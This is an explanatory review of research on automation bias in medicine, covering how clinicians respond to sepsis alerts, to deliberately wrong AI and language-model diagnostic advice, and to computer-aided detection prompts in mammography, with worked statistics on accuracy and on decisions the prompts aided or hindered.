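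*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* reports no such asymmetry. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) had 88 participants perform a simulated flight task along with a signalling task, using systems that were 90% or 60% reliable. False alarms affected compliance but not reliance on silence, and misses did the reverse, as would happen in ideal use.

One proposed explanation for the asymmetry is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and so lose confidence in the whole system. Wiczorek and colleagues doubt the simple version of this explanation, because their participants saw a cue on every trial and learned after each one whether their answer was correct. They suggest that people may fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, so that any sign of unreliability makes them unwilling to trust an all-clear. Hospital staff rarely learn about both kinds of error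 so consistently. A nurse often finds out within hours that an alert was false, but she may never hear that a patient without an alert developed sepsis after leaving her ward.

When a hospital lowers its alert threshold, false alarms increase and misses decrease at the same time, unlike in most of these experiments. Suppose the hospital in the example lowers the threshold until sensitivity is 90% and specificity 80%. The likelihood ratios become 4.5 and 0.125, which are still a factor of 36 apart. The ideal total shift is therefore still 3.58, but silence now accounts for 2.08 of it and alerts for 1.50, so staff should comply less with alerts and rely more on silence.

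Student pilots seem to have done this in Wickens and Colcombe's study of warnings about approaching aircraft, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Lowering the threshold of a simple two-state alert increased false alarms from 10 to 16 per 80 aircraft and reduced misses from 10 to 4. Compliance fell, but the pilots performed better on their main task, controlling the aircraft. This compares two separate experiments, so other differences between them could have contributed. The result still suggests that false alarms may do less harm to reliance on the alert's silence if they come with fewer misses.

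There is much less evidence from practising physicians. *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders* (2009) analysed a large reminder system for preventing further illness in patients with cardiovascular disease. It found evidence of compliance but none of reliance on silence, so physicians did not seem to treat the absence of a reminder as a reason to do less. Responses to sepsis alerts may differ. A physician can review cholesterol treatment at a routine appointment without a reminder, but a nurse with many patients may depend on an alert to decide whom to check next.

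### Prompts in simulated cancer searches

Psychologists at the University of Warwick have applied these measures to prompts on mammograms (breast X-rays). None of their participants were clinicians. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) trained 152 people from a university research panel to spot cancers inserted into normal mammograms. Each person judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. A message recommending recall appeared beside 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images.

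Overall, participants missed more cancers without a recall message and raised more false alarms with one. Patterson and Kunar call this an over-reliance effect, but an ideal reader would show the same pattern, because the probability of cancer was 18% with the message and 5% without it. Such a reader should require less evidence to report cancer when the message appears, and would therefore miss fewer cancers and raise more false alarms on those images. To show over-reliance, the log criteria with and without the message would have to differ by more than $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Even that test would be lenient, since nobody told the participants how accurate the messages were.

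On images without a recall message, some participants saw no message at all, while others saw an explicit one, such as "Cancer Absent". The criterion shifted more with explicit messages, although the system was equally accurate in both cases. People seem to give more weight to a stated all-clear than to no message. The green cue used by Wiczorek and colleagues may therefore have produced more reliance than the silence of a typical hospital alert would. However, participants who saw either "Cancer Likely" or nothing missed more cancers with the message than without it, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

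A mark on the image can also change $d'$. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) used red boxes to highlight suspicious areas in three experiments, each with 40 medically untrained participants. For images containing a cancer, the box surrounded it in 60% of cases, highlighted the wrong place in 20% and was absent in 20%. $d'$ was highest when the box was in the right place and lowest when it was in the wrong place. A box directs attention, so it can help someone find a cancer or miss one, as well as change how readily they report it. The model in which an alert moves only the criterion therefore doesn't fit this kind of advice.

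Kunar and Watson also tested whether warnings help. Telling participants that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer made no difference. When half of the images contained a cancer, a much stronger warning that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored reduced both misses and false alarms on images with a misplaced box. The improvement came from a higher $d'$, with no detectable change in the criterion for those images. But when only 10% of the images did, which is still far more than in real screening, the same warning reduced false alarms but not misses. Neither study included a group that never saw prompts, so the results can't show how much of the shift was compliance and how much was reliance on silence.

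## Testing clinicians with deliberately wrong advice

Kunar and Watson chose which of their images would have a misplaced red box, so they knew in advance where the advice was wrong. Researchers have done the same with clinicians in several experiments. They take cases with known answers, plant errors in some of the advice, and compare the clinicians' accuracy when the advice is wrong with their accuracy when it is right or absent.

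### Why researchers plant the errors

Real systems tend to make mistakes on hard cases, where people make mistakes too. Suppose readers working alone are right on 90% of easy images and 40% of hard ones, and an AI is right on every easy image and wrong on every hard one. The readers' accuracy will be 50 points lower where the AI is wrong, even if they never look at its output. Planting errors removes this problem if half the readers see right advice on an image and the other half see wrong advice on it. Any difference in accuracy beyond chance must then come from the advice.

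Let $a_R$, $a_0$ and $a_W$ be accuracy on the same cases with right advice, no advice and wrong advice. Then

$$a_R - a_W = (a_R - a_0) + (a_0 - a_W)$$

The first bracket is the benefit of right advice and the second is the harm of wrong advice. Experiments that compare only right and wrong advice measure the sum of the two, which can hide large differences:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
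| Accuracy with right advice | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy with no advice | 60% | 75% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 35% | 35% |
| Benefit of right advice | 20 points | 5 points |
| Harm of wrong advice | 25 points | 40 points |

The gap between right and wrong advice is 45 points in both groups. But if the advice is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, it raises overall accuracy only when

$$e < \frac{a_R - a_0}{a_R - a_W}$$

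Group 1 benefits from any system that is wrong less than 44% of the time, but for Group 2 the limit is 11%. The middle row is needed to tell the groups apart.

Separating the effect of a machine's advice from the effect of advice in general requires comparing the same advice attributed to a machine and to a person. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. According to Sánchez, the advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to take advice.

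Some studies count matches with the wrong advice instead of measuring accuracy. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, classifies a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. This measure has the same weakness as the 57% match rate in the Spanish consultations, because some residents might have chosen the same answer without the AI's suggestion.

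### Mammograms and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

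| Radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but little difference when it was right. The 11 members of the inexperienced group had an average of five months' experience, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. They were also significantly more likely than the other groups to follow suggestions that were too high, which in practice would tend to cause unnecessary follow-up rather than missed cancers.

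The fall from 80% to 20% reflects both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. If inexperienced readers would have rated half of these mammograms correctly on their own, each would account for about 30 points of the fall. An accuracy of 19.8% means that readers followed the wrong suggestion at most about 80% of the time, because a rating can be wrong without matching the suggestion. For example, a radiologist who sees category 4 suggested for a category 2 mammogram may settle on 3. She has not followed the advice, although it may have influenced her.

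The readers also rejected correct suggestions about one time in five, so they weren't simply copying. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced group would be right on about 62% of the 40 test mammograms and the very experienced group on about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced readers would therefore have done better by deferring completely, even though wrong advice affected them most. Their problem was telling good suggestions from bad ones, which Guo and her co-authors would call discrimination loss.

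In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The groups are tiny, but because the same scans were also read without AI, the fall measures the harm of wrong advice.

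### Flawed advice from a language model

Qazi, Ali and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested written advice in a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Physicians who didn't know each participant's group scored the answers, giving credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

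The average score was 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). Both groups had the same cases, so case difficulty can't explain the gap.

The effect on a physician who read a flawed recommendation was probably much larger than 14 points. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes a plan to compare scores from all the cases, including the three on which both groups had the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the altered cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for physicians, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the rest, the loss among those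 who consulted it was about 40 points. These figures are rough and depend on both assumptions, but they show how averaging over all cases and participants dilutes the effect of a wrong recommendation.

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course didn't make them immune to wrong advice. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

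The same team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians, in two groups, six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups saw deliberate errors in three of the six. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and the average of numerical ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

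Since both groups received the same errors, the difference between them isolates the effect of the cues, but it doesn't show how the cues worked. Physicians could have rejected more of the flawed recommendations, accepted more of the sound ones, or both, and only separate scores for the altered and unaltered cases can distinguish these. A physician who rejects a recommendation because the light is red may also just be relying on another automated system.

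Planted errors may be an unusually easy test for this remedy. ChatGPT did not make these mistakes itself, so there is little reason to expect other models to make them too. ChatGPT's own mistakes are more likely to occur on cases that the other models also get wrong, and then the traffic light could be green beside a wrong diagnosis. A trial using ChatGPT's own mistakes would show how much of the 7.6 points remains.

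### Outcomes that contradict the AI

In the experiments so far, participants had to judge each recommendation from the case itself. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) instead tested whether physicians can learn that an AI is wrong by seeing what happens to patients. They analysed responses from 105 physicians in one online experiment and 118 in another. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. Physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

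The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it.

| | Experiment 1: high | Experiment 1: low | Experiment 2: high | Experiment 2: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug's effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
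| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Physicians had no other information about the patients, so the 34- and 42-point gaps in treatment must come from the labels. In the first experiment, the label led to about five fewer recoveries out of 30 in each physician's "low sensitivity" group. Physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability and their general attitudes to AI did not predict how often they gave the drug. This is further evidence that trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for measuring reliance.

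Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggled to learn from the evidence. They acknowledge that deferring to a classification system may instead be reasonable when the disease is unfamiliar and nobody has said that the system is experimental. Physicians who began by believing the labels also didn't see overwhelming evidence against them. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones. With so few patients, the observed recovery rates of two groups with the same 70% chance of recovery will differ by 20 percentage points or more about one time in six. The physician also left only about three "high" patients untreated, too few to estimate how such patients did without the drug.

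That defence is weaker for the second experiment, where a typical physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at the same rate, which should have made a large benefit look implausible. However, some physicians may have misread the question and rated how often treated patients got better instead of how much the drug contributed. The ratings for "high" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are very close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients in both experiments.

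### When physicians hold firm

An experiment led by Orson Xu at Columbia University had a more encouraging result for physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes how nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that used a language model to explain its reasoning. The explanations improved lay participants' accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Assuming both figures start from the same baseline, such a tool would make lay people more accurate on average only if it were wrong less than about 38% of the time. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than physicians did. The Columbia article gives no figures for the physicians,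 so their accuracy may still have fallen slightly.

A study of 101 American radiologists seems to suggest that explanations can help experts catch an AI's mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned them to diagnose 20 published cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Compared with no AI, a step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 points (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2), a short answer by 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8), and a ranked list of five diagnoses by 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0).

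Spitzer and colleagues say step-by-step explanations worked better because they helped physicians judge whether GPT-4 was correct. The figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 30% of cases with a step-by-step explanation and in 63% to 80% with the list, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. The figure was 25% to 31% with the short answer, so the longer explanation didn't help them reject more errors than the short answer did. Radiologists did accept correct diagnoses more often with the step-by-step explanation (91% to 94%, against 81% to 90%).

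This study used GPT-4's own errors, so case difficulty is again a problem. GPT-4 was wrong in four cases when it reasoned step by step, five when it gave a short answer, and seven when it gave a ranked list and only the first diagnosis is counted. The formats therefore differed in which cases they got wrong as well as in how they presented the answer. Step-by-step explanations kept their advantage after statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was correct, but the advantage was no longer significant when the analysis was limited to cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. If researchers planted the errors, they could show the same wrong diagnosis for the same patient in all three formats, and any difference in how often radiologists followed it would come from the format.

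Physicians may have resisted wrong advice at Columbia, but not in Pakistan or in the mammography experiment, because they had more independent knowledge to bring to the task. The physicians treating an invented disease had none, and the inexperienced mammogram readers had little. A physician looking at a skin lesion can compare the AI's explanation with the lesion and with others she has seen. Experience isn't a complete explanation, though, since the very experienced mammogram readers were still far less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Differences in stakes can't explain the results, because none of these decisions affected a real patient.

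Whether clinicians see the advice before or after forming their own judgment also matters, as it did for the veterinary radiologists. Physicians in the Columbia experiment deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first, particularly when it came with a language-model explanation. But asking clinicians to think first could also reduce the benefit of correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. To choose between the two orders, a hospital needs to know how often its system is wrong and how clinicians respond when it is.

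### From the experiment to the ward

A planted-error experiment measures how susceptible clinicians are to wrong advice. How much harm wrong advice does in practice also depends on how common it is. If the two accuracies stay the same, overall accuracy at an error rate $e$ is

$$a(e) = (1-e)\,a_R + e\,a_W$$

For the inexperienced mammogram readers, this gives 62% at the experiment's error rate of 30% and 77% at an error rate of 5%. Both figures assume that the readers' accuracy with correct advice and with wrong advice stays the same when the error rate changes. But people who rarely see an error may check less carefully, so their accuracy when one does appear could be lower than 19.8%. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which may have led readers to trust the advice, and the errors that followed may have reduced that trust.

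Sánchez observes that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. That is a fair criticism of an experiment about mammography, but sepsis alerts are wrong more often. In the Boston hospitals, more than 85% of the stays that the model flagged did not involve sepsis. An experiment in which half of the advice is wrong would make a sepsis alert seem much more accurate than it is.

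Disease is also usually more common in experiments than in practice. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how radiologists respond to AI in a test set where half the women had cancer. In the large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists found about five or six cancers per 1,000 women. A reader who expects cancer in half of the images has good reason to believe AI when it marks one as suspicious, so a reader who follows a false alarm in the test may not follow it in screening.

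Written cases also remove many opportunities to notice a mistake. Physicians in the first Qazi trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and could look things up, but they could not re-examine the patient, wait for another test or see that the treatment wasn't working. In practice, clinicians correct some wrong diagnoses when the next blood result arrives, but the trial's scoring would not distinguish these from errors that nobody ever corrects.

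Knowing that they are being tested probably affects participants in the opposite direction. The physicians in both Qazi trials had trained in AI beforehand and knew that researchers were studying their answers. *Trust or Verify?* went online before the first trial began and mentions deliberately flawed recommendations, so a curious participant could have learned of them. The researchers presented the cases in random order, which made any pattern harder to spot. Suspicious participants would have looked harder for errors than they do at work, but others may have made less effort because no patient was at risk. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Studies of naturally occurring wrong prompts can help, although their results again depend on how hard the cases are.

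### Planted cases in live care

Experiments outside the clinic don't show how staff respond to wrong advice during an ordinary shift. A hospital should not test this by giving deliberately wrong advice about a real patient. A trial of two treatments is usually acceptable because nobody yet knows which is better, but researchers who planted errors would know that one group was receiving worse information. Planning to correct the advice a minute later doesn't make this acceptable, because the clinician may already have acted or the correction may fail to appear.

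The hospital could instead plant an entire case among the real ones. A radiology department might add an old mammogram with a known outcome to the day's list under an invented name, attach a wrong AI suggestion, and delete the case once the radiologist has signed the report. This is feasible because radiologists often work from images without meeting the patient. It would not work for a sepsis alert, because a nurse who responded would find no patient.

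Planted patients would still have drawbacks. Each one takes time from a real patient, and a mistake in deleting the record could lead to a false entry in the statistics or a letter to someone who never had the scan. The most serious risk is that staff who know about the tests might mistake a real alert for a test and respond more slowly. Planted cases are therefore much easier to justify in routine screening, where a few minutes rarely matter, than in emergency care.

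Staff should agree to the scheme beforehand, which they can do without knowing which cases are tests. Knowing that some cases are tests would probably make them more careful. That would bias a one-off experiment, but if planted cases are a permanent part of the work, the extra care will last, and the test measures how the department now behaves.

Testing before a system goes live avoids most of these problems. Gaube and colleagues suggest a calibration phase in which physicians work through test cases chosen to show the system's strengths and weaknesses, though they say the details are an open question. If the hospital randomized whether each physician saw right, wrong or no advice on each case, the same session could measure accuracy under all three conditions. Staff could learn the correct answers immediately afterwards. Sánchez proposes regular audits of how clinicians perform without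 AI, which would keep the estimate of unaided accuracy up to date. He notes that nobody yet knows how often to run them or how small a change they could detect.

The number of planted cases also limits what a hospital can learn. If radiologists follow wrong suggestions 30% of the time, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 planted errors. At one per 100 real cases, a department would need to read about 8,000 real cases. It could then estimate its overall rate, but if twenty radiologists shared the work, each would see only four planted errors, too few to rank or discipline individuals fairly.

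## Effects by case and by reader in computer-aided mammography

An average can hide opposite effects on different patients or clinicians. The best-known example comes from breast screening, where specialists read mammograms and decide which women to recall for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software places marks, called prompts, on areas the reader might have overlooked. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology* reports that American regulators first approved such software in 1998 and by 2016 over 92% of American facilities offering digital mammography used it.

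### A trial with no average effect

In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) tested a product called ImageChecker with 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians in England. Each of the 50 readers judged 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer. Screening had detected 40 of these cancers and missed the other 20.

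Every reader judged the films once with prompts and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. Unlike in the before-and-after protocol, readers did not have to commit to an answer just before seeing the prompts.

The prompts made no significant difference. The 95% interval for sensitivity was 76% to 80% both with and without them, and specificity was nearly the same. In a second study, 35 readers judged 120 films that the researchers chose to favour the software. Sensitivity rose from 78% to 81%, but the interval for the difference (−0.3 to 6.4 points) included zero. Taylor and colleagues suggested that the software gave too many false prompts and missed too many subtle cancers to be useful.

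### Readings that improved and readings that got worse

For each reader and film, call the decision "aided" if it was right only with prompts and "hindered" if it was right only without them. Then

$$P(\text{right with prompts}) = P(\text{right both times}) + P(\text{aided})$$

$$P(\text{right without prompts}) = P(\text{right both times}) + P(\text{hindered})$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

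$$\text{net effect} = P(\text{aided}) - P(\text{hindered})$$

A net effect of zero can therefore mean that no decisions changed, or that 20% improved and 20% got worse.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, counted both kinds of change in the data from Taylor's trial:

| Films | Aided | Hindered | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
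| Cancer, software marked it | 147 | 113 | +34 |
| Cancer, software missed it | 73 | 89 | −16 |
| All cancers (2,988 pairs of readings) | 220 | 202 | +18 |
| Normal, no prompts | 103 | 42 | +61 |
| Normal, false prompts | 443 | 495 | −52 |
| All normal films (5,986 pairs of readings) | 546 | 537 | +9 |

About one decision in six differed between the two sessions, but the net gain was only 0.6 percentage points for cancers and 0.2 for normal films.

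Many of these changes probably came from seeing the film a second time, but without a second unaided session, the trial could not measure how many. The 220 aided readings therefore cannot all be counted as successes for the software. However, random changes should produce roughly as many improvements as deteriorations, so a clear imbalance within a row is evidence of a real effect.

The imbalance between helped and hindered readings was clearest for normal films with no prompts, where readers' false recalls fell from 15.5% to 9.7%. The average for all normal films doesn't show this benefit because only 21 of the 120 had no prompts, and readers did slightly worse on the other 99. For cancers, the balance of helped and hindered readings differed significantly between those the software marked and those it missed (p = 0.03). But for the missed cancers, the difference between 73 helped and 89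 hindered readings could easily be due to chance, so these figures alone don't establish that the lack of correct prompts did harm.

The counts also show that readers did not use all the help available from the software. Without prompts, they missed cancers in 741 readings, and the software had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of these. If prompts had led readers to recall the women in all 314 readings without changing any of their other correct decisions, sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 points.

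### Difficulty, ability and impact

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the same trial to find out whether the effect depended on the cancer and the reader. They began with a score for each:

$$d = \text{share of unaided readers who missed the cancer}$$

$$s = \text{reader's unaided sensitivity} + \text{unaided specificity} - 1$$

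A reader who recalls 48 of the 60 cancers and clears 96 of the 120 normal films has an ability score of $0.8 + 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$. Someone who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The cases also varied widely in difficulty, and all 50 readers recalled the same 18 cancers without help.

The next step was to estimate the probability $p$ that a reader of ability $s$ would recall a cancer of difficulty $d$. Povyakalo and colleagues fitted one logistic model to the readings without prompts and another to the readings with prompts. Each had the general form

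$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{constant} + \text{terms in } d + \text{terms in } s + \text{terms in } d \times s$$

after a transformation of $d$ and $s$. The product terms allow the effect of difficulty to vary with the reader's ability. A stepwise procedure chose the terms, adding one only if it improved the fit enough to justify a more complicated model. The estimated impact of the prompts is the difference between the two predictions:

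$$\text{impact}(d,s) = p_{\text{with}}(d,s) - p_{\text{without}}(d,s)$$

With computer aid, the predicted chance of recall rose most, from 66% to 75%, for a reader with an ability of 0.51 and a cancer of difficulty 0.28. It fell most, from 74% to 51%, for a reader with an ability of 0.76 and a cancer of difficulty 0.50. The researchers found the same pattern when they directly modelled the decisions that the computer aided and those it hindered, then subtracted one probability from the other, which also gives the change in the chance of recall.

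They then used a map of these estimates to divide the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.50, and returned to the original readings:

| Readers | Cancers | Sensitivity without prompts | Change with prompts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating | 45 easier | 89.8% | +1.6 points (0.3 to 2.8) |
| 6 most discriminating | 15 harder | 40.4% | −14.5 points (−25.7 to −3.4) |

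The first row covers 66% of all cancer readings and the second 3%. Weighted by those shares, the two changes give a net gain of about 0.6 points ($0.66 \times 1.6 - 0.03 \times 14.5$), which matches the net effect in the whole trial. The remaining combinations of readers and cancers must therefore have contributed almost nothing overall.

If these effects are real, the average depends heavily on who reads the films. For example, if half the readers at a screening centre were in the most discriminating group and the mix of cancers stayed the same, the same two changes would produce a loss of about 1.2 points ($0.375 \times 1.6 - 0.125 \times 14.5$).

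### Why the evidence for harm is weak

The estimated loss for the best readers depends on very little data. Six readers judging 15 cancers produced only about 90 readings in each condition, so a fall of 14.5 percentage points is about 13 readings. Povyakalo and colleagues, who describe their analysis as exploratory, also chose the dividing lines after seeing where the models predicted gains and losses. The intervals in the table don't account for that choice and would probably be wider if they did. Taylor and colleagues had already looked for a difference in effect between more and less able readers and found no evidence of one.

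The models are also least reliable at the extremes. Only one reader had an ability near 0.76, so the largest predicted loss describes a single person. The models predicted an even larger loss for that reader, from 71% to 28%, when fitted to cancers that the software had marked correctly. It is hard to see why correct prompts would do so much damage. For cancers detected at screening, the reader with the lowest ability score had both the largest gain and the largest loss, each about 30 points.

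Regression to the mean may account for part of the pattern. The unaided readings determined which readers counted as most discriminating and were also the baseline for measuring the change. A reader who happened to do well in the unaided session was more likely to be among the top six, and would tend to do worse in the prompted session even if the prompts had no effect. Likewise, a reader who happened to do badly unaided would seem to benefit from the prompts.

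Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the correlation between readers' ability scores and their unaided sensitivity was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). That isn't very reassuring, since sensitivity is part of the ability score. Without prompts, the top six readers recalled 40.4% of the harder cancers, and the other readers recalled 29.3%. If that advantage was entirely luck, the top six's sensitivity would have fallen by about 11 points even if the prompts had no effect. Some of the advantage was probably skill, because the score also depends on 120 normal films, but the harm from the prompts could be much smaller than 14.5 points.

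Choosing the harder cancers by their unaided results creates a bias toward fewer misses with prompts, because some cancers will have seemed hard by chance and should look easier in the prompted session. This bias can't explain why the best readers missed more of the harder cancers with prompts. It should also be small, because 50 readers judged each cancer.

### Cancers the software failed to mark

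Taylor's films included too few cancers without correct prompts to measure how much missing or misplaced prompts misled readers. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 films, 30 of which showed cancer. Among those 30, the software had marked the cancer correctly in 10, prompted only the wrong areas in 11, and given no prompts in 9. These errors were the software's own, unlike the planted errors described in the previous section.

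Twenty readers from the original trial judged the films with prompts and recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers could not tell whether the software had misled them or the cancers were simply hard to see, so they asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without prompts. They then excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the mammogram, based on the opinions of six experienced readers. The results for the remaining films were:

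| Films | Correct with prompts | Correct without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 remaining cancers | 61% | 73% |
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 9 cancers with prompts only in the wrong place | 55% | 67% |
| 5 cancers with no prompts | 33% | 54% |
| 30 normal films | 90% | 86% |

Alberdi and colleagues interpret the low sensitivity with prompts as evidence that the software's errors harmed readers' decisions. But the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The group with prompts also did nine percentage points worse on correctly marked cancers, where prompts should have helped. That difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the groups may have differed in some other way. If a nine-point gap applied to every cancer, the software's errors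 would account for about 12 points of the loss on cancers with no prompts and three points on those with prompts in the wrong place. The 12-point figure is based on only five films.

In signal detection terms, the readers with prompts seem to have differed mainly in being less ready to recall women. Their sensitivity ($d'$), calculated from the overall rates in the table, was close to the other group's (1.56 against 1.69), but their criterion was higher (0.50 against 0.23). On normal films with no prompts, they made false recalls in 6% of readings, compared with 12% for the group without prompts, as would be expected if they took the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film was normal.

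Treating an unmarked film as reassuring was sensible in the original trial, where fewer than one in five such films showed cancer. In the new set, one in three did, and nobody had told the readers about the change. Of the ten readers who later completed a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the prompts more useful because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

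A missing prompt could lead a reader to search less carefully, or to dismiss a doubtful feature she had already noticed. Observations of readers at work support the second explanation. Some used prompts to decide whether a feature was suspicious, although the software was only meant to draw attention to it. In the 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues quote one reader as saying, "without the prompt I'd probably let it go".

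The same team later went back to the readers' notes from Taylor's trial to see which features had led to each recall. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues report that readers were more likely to judge a cancerous area malignant if the software had marked it, and less likely if it had not, than when they read the same film without prompts. These opposite effects again largely cancelled out. About 13.5% of recalls of women with cancer were for the wrong feature, whether or not the reader saw prompts. A reader can therefore correctly recall a patient without having found the cancer, and a record of recall decisions alone would not show this.

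In a study that Alberdi and colleagues summarize, Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. The radiologists were more sensitive to visible cancers that the software marked and less sensitive to those it did not. This makes it more likely that missing prompts can do harm, but it doesn't confirm the claim that the best readers are harmed most.

### A null result with few changes

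A later study found no average effect for a different reason. Yee (2014), in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*, reports that Elodia Cole and colleagues tested two CAD systems, each on 300 digital mammograms, half of them with cancer. Fourteen radiologists used one system and 15 used the other, judging each mammogram first without CAD and then with it.

The average AUC was 0.71 without CAD and 0.72 with it for both systems. Radiologists left their cancer rating unchanged in 97.6% of cases with one system and 98% with the other. CAD therefore helped or hindered their ratings in at most 2.4% of cases, which left little room for large opposite effects across the whole set. Readers could have benefited from changing more ratings, since their sensitivity without CAD was about 50% and the software marked about three-quarters of the cancers.

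The 2% figure isn't directly comparable with the one in six decisions that differed in Taylor's trial, because Cole used the before-and-after protocol. That protocol avoids much of the random variation between sessions but tends to discourage readers from changing their decisions.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers who know prompts are coming may be less ready to recall a woman on their first look. In Cole's study, this would affect judgements both before and after CAD, so comparing the two would not show the harm.

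Even with so few changes, the effect varied by reader. Four of the 14 readers using one system and four of the 15 using the other had significantly better AUC and sensitivity with CAD. Cole found no link between these improvements and less experience with mammography.

### Variation among radiologists using newer AI

The tools in these studies are now mainly of historical interest. In Taylor's trial, ImageChecker's prompts were marks on a sheet of paper, while newer deep-learning systems can give a probability for each of many possible findings. Their effects still vary between readers and cases, but not in the way Povyakalo and colleagues described.

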